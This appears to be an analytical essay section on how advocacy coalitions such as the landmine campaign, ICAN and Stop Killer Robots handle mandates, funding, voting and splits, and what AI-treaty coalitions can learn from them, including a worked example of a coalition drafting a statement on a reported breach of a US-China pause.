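The campaigns' own documents, which are meant to attract members and donors, contain almost nothing about internal quarrels. The Nobel prize caused some friction among the landmine campaigners. Hundreds of organisations claimed a share of the credit, and a French charity bought newspaper advertisements announcing that 320,000 people in France had won, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Campaign to Sweep Away Danger*. Williams also fell out publicly with the head of the American veterans' foundation that had hired her to start the campaign.

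Four of the eleven organisations listed on Stop Killer Robots' steering committee in 2018 had left it by 2025. They may have left because of ordinary rotation or a disagreement, but an outsider can't tell which.

Studying only coalitions that survived, like these, can also overstate what their rules achieved. Suppose 20 coalitions adopt ICAN's rules and 16 of them break up. Anyone who studies only the remaining four will find that all of them had the rules, and may conclude that the rules saved them. A fair test would include coalitions that broke up under the same rules and others that survived without them, but the rules of collapsed coalitions are rarely available online.

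The three campaigns are also not independent of each other. Human Rights Watch chairs the landmine campaign and coordinated Stop Killer Robots until 2021. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, sits on the steering groups of both ICAN and Stop Killer Robots. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, funds ICAN and helps to govern Stop Killer Robots. People who move between these campaigns probably take familiar rules with them, so the similarities between the campaigns' rules are weak evidence that the rules work.

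### Seven rules and what they cost

Limiting a coalition to a single issue keeps out disputes about other issues. ICAN's partners may pursue other goals that fit with the campaign's, but they do so under their own names. The drawback is that the coalition stays silent on subjects some members care about more than the shared one.

Stop Killer Robots has changed its mandate at least twice. In 2018 it wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, and by 2021 it wanted a treaty "prohibiting and regulating" autonomous weapons. In the campaign's *Annual Report 2025*, executive director Nicole van Rooijen announced that it had widened its work to AI systems that help armed forces choose targets, because these were already contributing to civilian harm. Membership grew by 10% that year, so the change did no obvious damage, but an organisation that joined for the ban in 2018 now belongs to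 a rather different campaign. AI coalitions will face the same pressure as the technology changes. They could require a larger majority for changes to the mandate than for other decisions.

A founding text that demands the same limits of every country settles in advance whether the demand covers a particular one. But it can make domestic campaigning awkward. An American member may want to support a bill that binds only American companies, and critics would quote the founding text against it. The landmine campaign pressed for national, regional and international measures at the same time. An AI coalition could likewise ask for a limit on every country while letting members support national steps under their own names. People who think any one-sided step helps China won't accept this, but the coalition would at least have explained its position before the bill appeared.

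The coalition also needs one published standard for criticising any government, covering what triggers a statement, what evidence is required and how soon the coalition will respond. Criticism based on measurements is the easiest to defend. ICAN's *Annual Report 2025* describes a yearly study of what each of the nine nuclear-armed states spends on its weapons. Judgements are harder to apply evenly. The same report calls the Israeli and American attacks on Iran a violation of international law, and anyone accusing ICAN of bias would probably start with that sentence rather than the spending figures.

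A coalition that applied the same standard to American and Chinese AI companies would probably still criticise the American ones more often, and look biased as a result, because outsiders learn much less about Chinese laboratories. Employees of American companies talk to reporters, and Congress holds hearings. The coalition could look a little less biased by publishing what it tried and failed to find out about each country.

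A coalition should at least disclose who funds it. ICAN names the governments of Austria, Malta and New Zealand among its donors, but it describes two other donors only as private foundations, one American and one based in Geneva, and gives no amounts. Stop Killer Robots gets most of its money through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, which passes on other people's donations, so its name doesn't reveal the original donors. Charities often do this for good reasons, but an AI coalition accused of taking foreign money would need to publish the name of every large donor, the amount given and any conditions.

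A coalition may also want to refuse money from some donors. ICAN's three government donors have all joined the treaty it promotes, so a critic could claim that they bought an advocate, though more likely they funded one that already agreed with them. An AI coalition could take Norwegian money on similar terms. Money from Washington, Beijing or an AI company would give the coalition's accusers the financial evidence they have so far lacked. Refusing that money would be expensive for most groups. ICAN received about 2.2 million Swiss francs in 2025, roughly a third of what the Future of Life Institute was prepared to spend on advertising about AI.

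Partnership on AI, a non-profit that technology companies helped to set up, takes a middle course. Its *Transparency and Governance* treats companies' main contributions as general support that they can't reserve for a particular project. This prevents a company from paying for a convenient report, but the company can still stop giving the following year.

Requiring consensus protects a small member from decisions its supporters would not forgive. It also lets any member, even one that joined for that purpose, prevent the coalition from speaking. Majority voting removes this veto, but members who lose a vote may leave or keep opposing the decision, as happened in Japan after the 1963 vote.

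Under Stop Killer Robots' 2018 voting rule, four organisations could commit the whole coalition. On a committee of 12, the rule required 7 members to attend a meeting and a majority of those present to agree. ICAN's rule would require 7 votes from a steering group of the same size. There is no sign that four organisations ever forced a decision through, and Stop Killer Robots' rules also called for broad consultation on core policy. But a coalition that expects to argue about rival powers shouldn't let a third of its committee decide.

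National groups that are free to choose their own arguments can use the ones that work locally. ICAN Australia's *Who we are* describes a group with its own board, staff and donors. The group has also held a seat on ICAN's steering group since 2025. This freedom is risky because people in one country read what the coalition tells another. If an American group argues that a treaty would preserve the American lead in AI while a Brazilian group argues that it would end that lead, opponents can publish the two arguments side by side. National groups could choose their own reasons and examples, provided they don't change the coalition's demand or contradict each other on facts.

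Members also need an agreed way to leave. Stop Killer Robots lets them resign at any time by email, but its procedures don't cover who announces the departure or whether the member's name comes off earlier statements. Losing a member that manages the coalition's money or staff can cause worse problems. Until 2025 one member, Mines Action Canada, managed both for the campaign. If it had resigned in a dispute, the others would have suddenly needed a new bank account and a new employer for the staff.

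An exit rule might require 30 days' notice, a private conversation and a short announcement that both sides accept. Making it easier to leave might lead more members to do so, but a member that stays only because leaving is awkward can do more harm than one that leaves politely.

### What AI campaigns publish about themselves

PauseAI Global's *Legal Information* describes a Dutch foundation with charitable status and three unpaid board members. The foundation promised an annual report by mid-2026. The page lists types of income (donations, merchandise and grants) but not donors, though PauseAI has a separate page about its funding.

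PauseAI's national groups have less freedom than ICAN's partners. *National Groups* says PauseAI Global expects them to follow the central strategy, including its approach to communication, while adapting it to local conditions. PauseAI Global also requires new local groups to get approval before using its resources. These rules make it easier to keep one message, but an established union or church would be unlikely to accept them.

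The relationship between PauseAI US and PauseAI Global is confusing. PauseAI Global has listed Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, among the leaders of its national chapters, but more recently it described PauseAI US as a distinct entity with different leadership and a different approach. A reporter could reasonably conclude either that PauseAI Global answers for statements by PauseAI US or that it doesn't. Any coalition that PauseAI joined would need to know which of the two organizations had joined.

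Relying on the global organisation for money also limits the national groups' independence. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the global organisation could fund the British group only until the middle of 2026, and the group had secured no funding after that. A national group in that position has a strong reason not to disagree with the global organisation, even if it is free to.

The open letters have even less structure. Neither the Red Lines call nor the Future of Life Institute's two texts seem to have a steering group that the signers elect, so a signer who dislikes what the organisers say next can only ask to come off the list. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the institute its largest donation by far, in cryptocurrency, in 2021. Readers who look up the institute as well as the statement can therefore largely tell who pays. To turn the organisations behind its Pro-Human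 Declaration into a coalition, the institute would have to share control with groups that contribute none of the money.

### Sixty members and a broken pause

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to stop training AI models above a fixed limit, and inspectors report that a laboratory in China has exceeded it. A coalition of 60 member groups, with a steering group of 12, has promised to comment on any breach within three days. Twelve member groups object to naming China. Five work with people in China whom the authorities might punish, four think the inspectors' report is too preliminary, and three fear that the American government will use the statement as an excuse to abandon the agreement.

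The first draft reads "China has broken the pause". It has 48 supporters, but it claims more than the inspectors found. They reported on a laboratory and don't know whether the government approved the training.

The second draft attributes the finding to the inspectors and names the laboratory's country. It asks the Chinese government to stop the training and let the inspectors return, and adds that the United States remains bound by the pause. The attribution satisfies the four members who doubted the evidence, and the sentence about the United States satisfies the three who feared giving it an excuse. The other five can't sign any criticism of China, however careful.

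Someone then suggests not naming the country. The five are relieved, but 15 other members refuse because the inspectors' report already names China and they think leaving it out would look like a cover-up.

| Draft | For | Against | Consensus | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China has broken the pause | 48 | 12 | Fails | Passes |
| Inspectors report a breach by a laboratory in China | 55 | 5 | Fails | Passes |
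| A laboratory has broken the pause | 45 | 15 | Fails | Passes |

Under consensus all three drafts fail, and the third day passes without a statement. Because the coalition promised to comment on every breach, its silence would look like protection for China, though members may have thought of silence as neutral when they adopted the rule. The coalition would keep all 60 members that week but might lose some of the 15 soon afterwards.

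Every draft would pass a majority vote, so the outcome depends on which one the chair puts to the vote first. A nervous chair could propose the vaguest text, collect 45 votes and close the meeting, even though another draft has ten more supporters. The members should choose between the drafts before they vote on whether to publish. The second draft would probably win, since the fewest members oppose it.

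The result also depends on who votes. If seven of the original twelve objectors sat on the steering group, the first draft would lose there by 7 to 5, even though 80% of the members support it. The second draft would pass by 7 to 5 even if all five of its opponents had seats, so careful drafting has made the result less dependent on who is in the group.

The coalition publishes the second draft in its own name, without a list of members, because American critics could see from five missing names whom to accuse next. The five can remain members and may say that they took no part, but two resign because their names are still on the coalition's website and their partners in China are worried. The coalition ends the week with 58 members, having kept its promise.

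This result depends on a lopsided vote. A draft that passed 31 to 29 would satisfy the same rule, but publishing it would be unwise. Requiring a two-thirds majority for statements about governments, or 40 votes out of 60, would stop a narrow majority from speaking for a divided coalition, and all three drafts here would still have passed.

The coalition could also test its wording by replacing "China" with "the United States" and asking whether the same members would still sign. If many of them changed their minds, redrafting would not fix the problem.

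### Signs of a split, and five responses

Signs of trouble usually appear before a member resigns. A member that attends meetings but has stopped signing joint statements may be preparing to leave. Members may also start to gather in separate camps before meetings and arrive with fixed positions, or bring extra supporters to a vote. Long arguments about minutes, quorums and invitations can mean that members no longer expect to persuade each other, as can judging a phrase by who proposed it.

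Stop Killer Robots' 2018 rules had the steering committee review any of its members that missed more than three meetings in a row or answered no messages for over six months. Six months is too long to wait when a dispute may break out in a weekend, but a coordinator can easily record attendance and signatures. These signs produce many false alarms, because understaffed charities miss meetings and healthy coalitions argue too.

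The possible responses differ mainly in how hard they are to reverse, so it makes sense to start with the mildest, which is to narrow the mandate. Dropping the disputed subject does little harm, keeps everyone in and lets the coalition return to it later. The Japanese survivors' confederation recovered this way in 1966. Narrowing the mandate works only when the members have other worthwhile things to do together. A coalition for an AI treaty could stop commenting on chip exports for a while, but it could hardly stop commenting on breaches of the treaty.

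If the subject is too central to drop, the coalition can let members who lose a vote attach a short dissenting note explaining why they disagree, as judges do. The majority can then publish its statement, and the dissenters have something to show their supporters. But reporters may quote the note and ignore the statement. Notes also don't suit members whose reasons are dangerous to publish, like the five with partners in China.

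When the same members dissent every time, they may do better as a separate campaign that shares a common text with the first. This suits groups that disagree about methods, or about how to treat one government, but would support the same treaty. Each campaign can then speak without negotiating every sentence. The landmine and cluster munitions campaigns kept separate demands while sharing staff and a board. The main drawback is competition, since both campaigns will approach the same foundations, and a minister who dislikes one can claim to be listening to the other.

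Exclusion is for members that break an agreed rule, for example by hiding a donor or issuing statements in the coalition's name. The argument for it is that the other members can't work properly while one is deceiving or obstructing them. But exclusion is easy to abuse, and it may not satisfy outside accusers, as SANE found.

Stop Killer Robots' steering committee can revoke a membership at its "sole discretion", and the listed grounds include an accusation of illegal activity, even an unproven one. In an AI coalition, a hostile senator could help remove a member under that rule by accusing it of working for China. A safer rule would require a written charge based on the member's conduct, give the member a chance to reply, and let members outside the steering committee hear an appeal.

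The last resort is to dissolve the coalition. If half the members leave, those who remain keep the name, the mailing list and the reputation, and may use them to promote a position that most of the founders would have rejected. Dissolution prevents that, and it spares both sides years of argument over which is the real coalition. The founders could agree at the start that the name lapses if half the members resign within a year, and that unspent money goes back to the donors. But that rule would let any organised half destroy the coalition, so some founders will prefer to risk the argument. The landmine campaign had little to fight over in its early years because it had no central office, but a coalition with millions of dollars for advertising would have much more.
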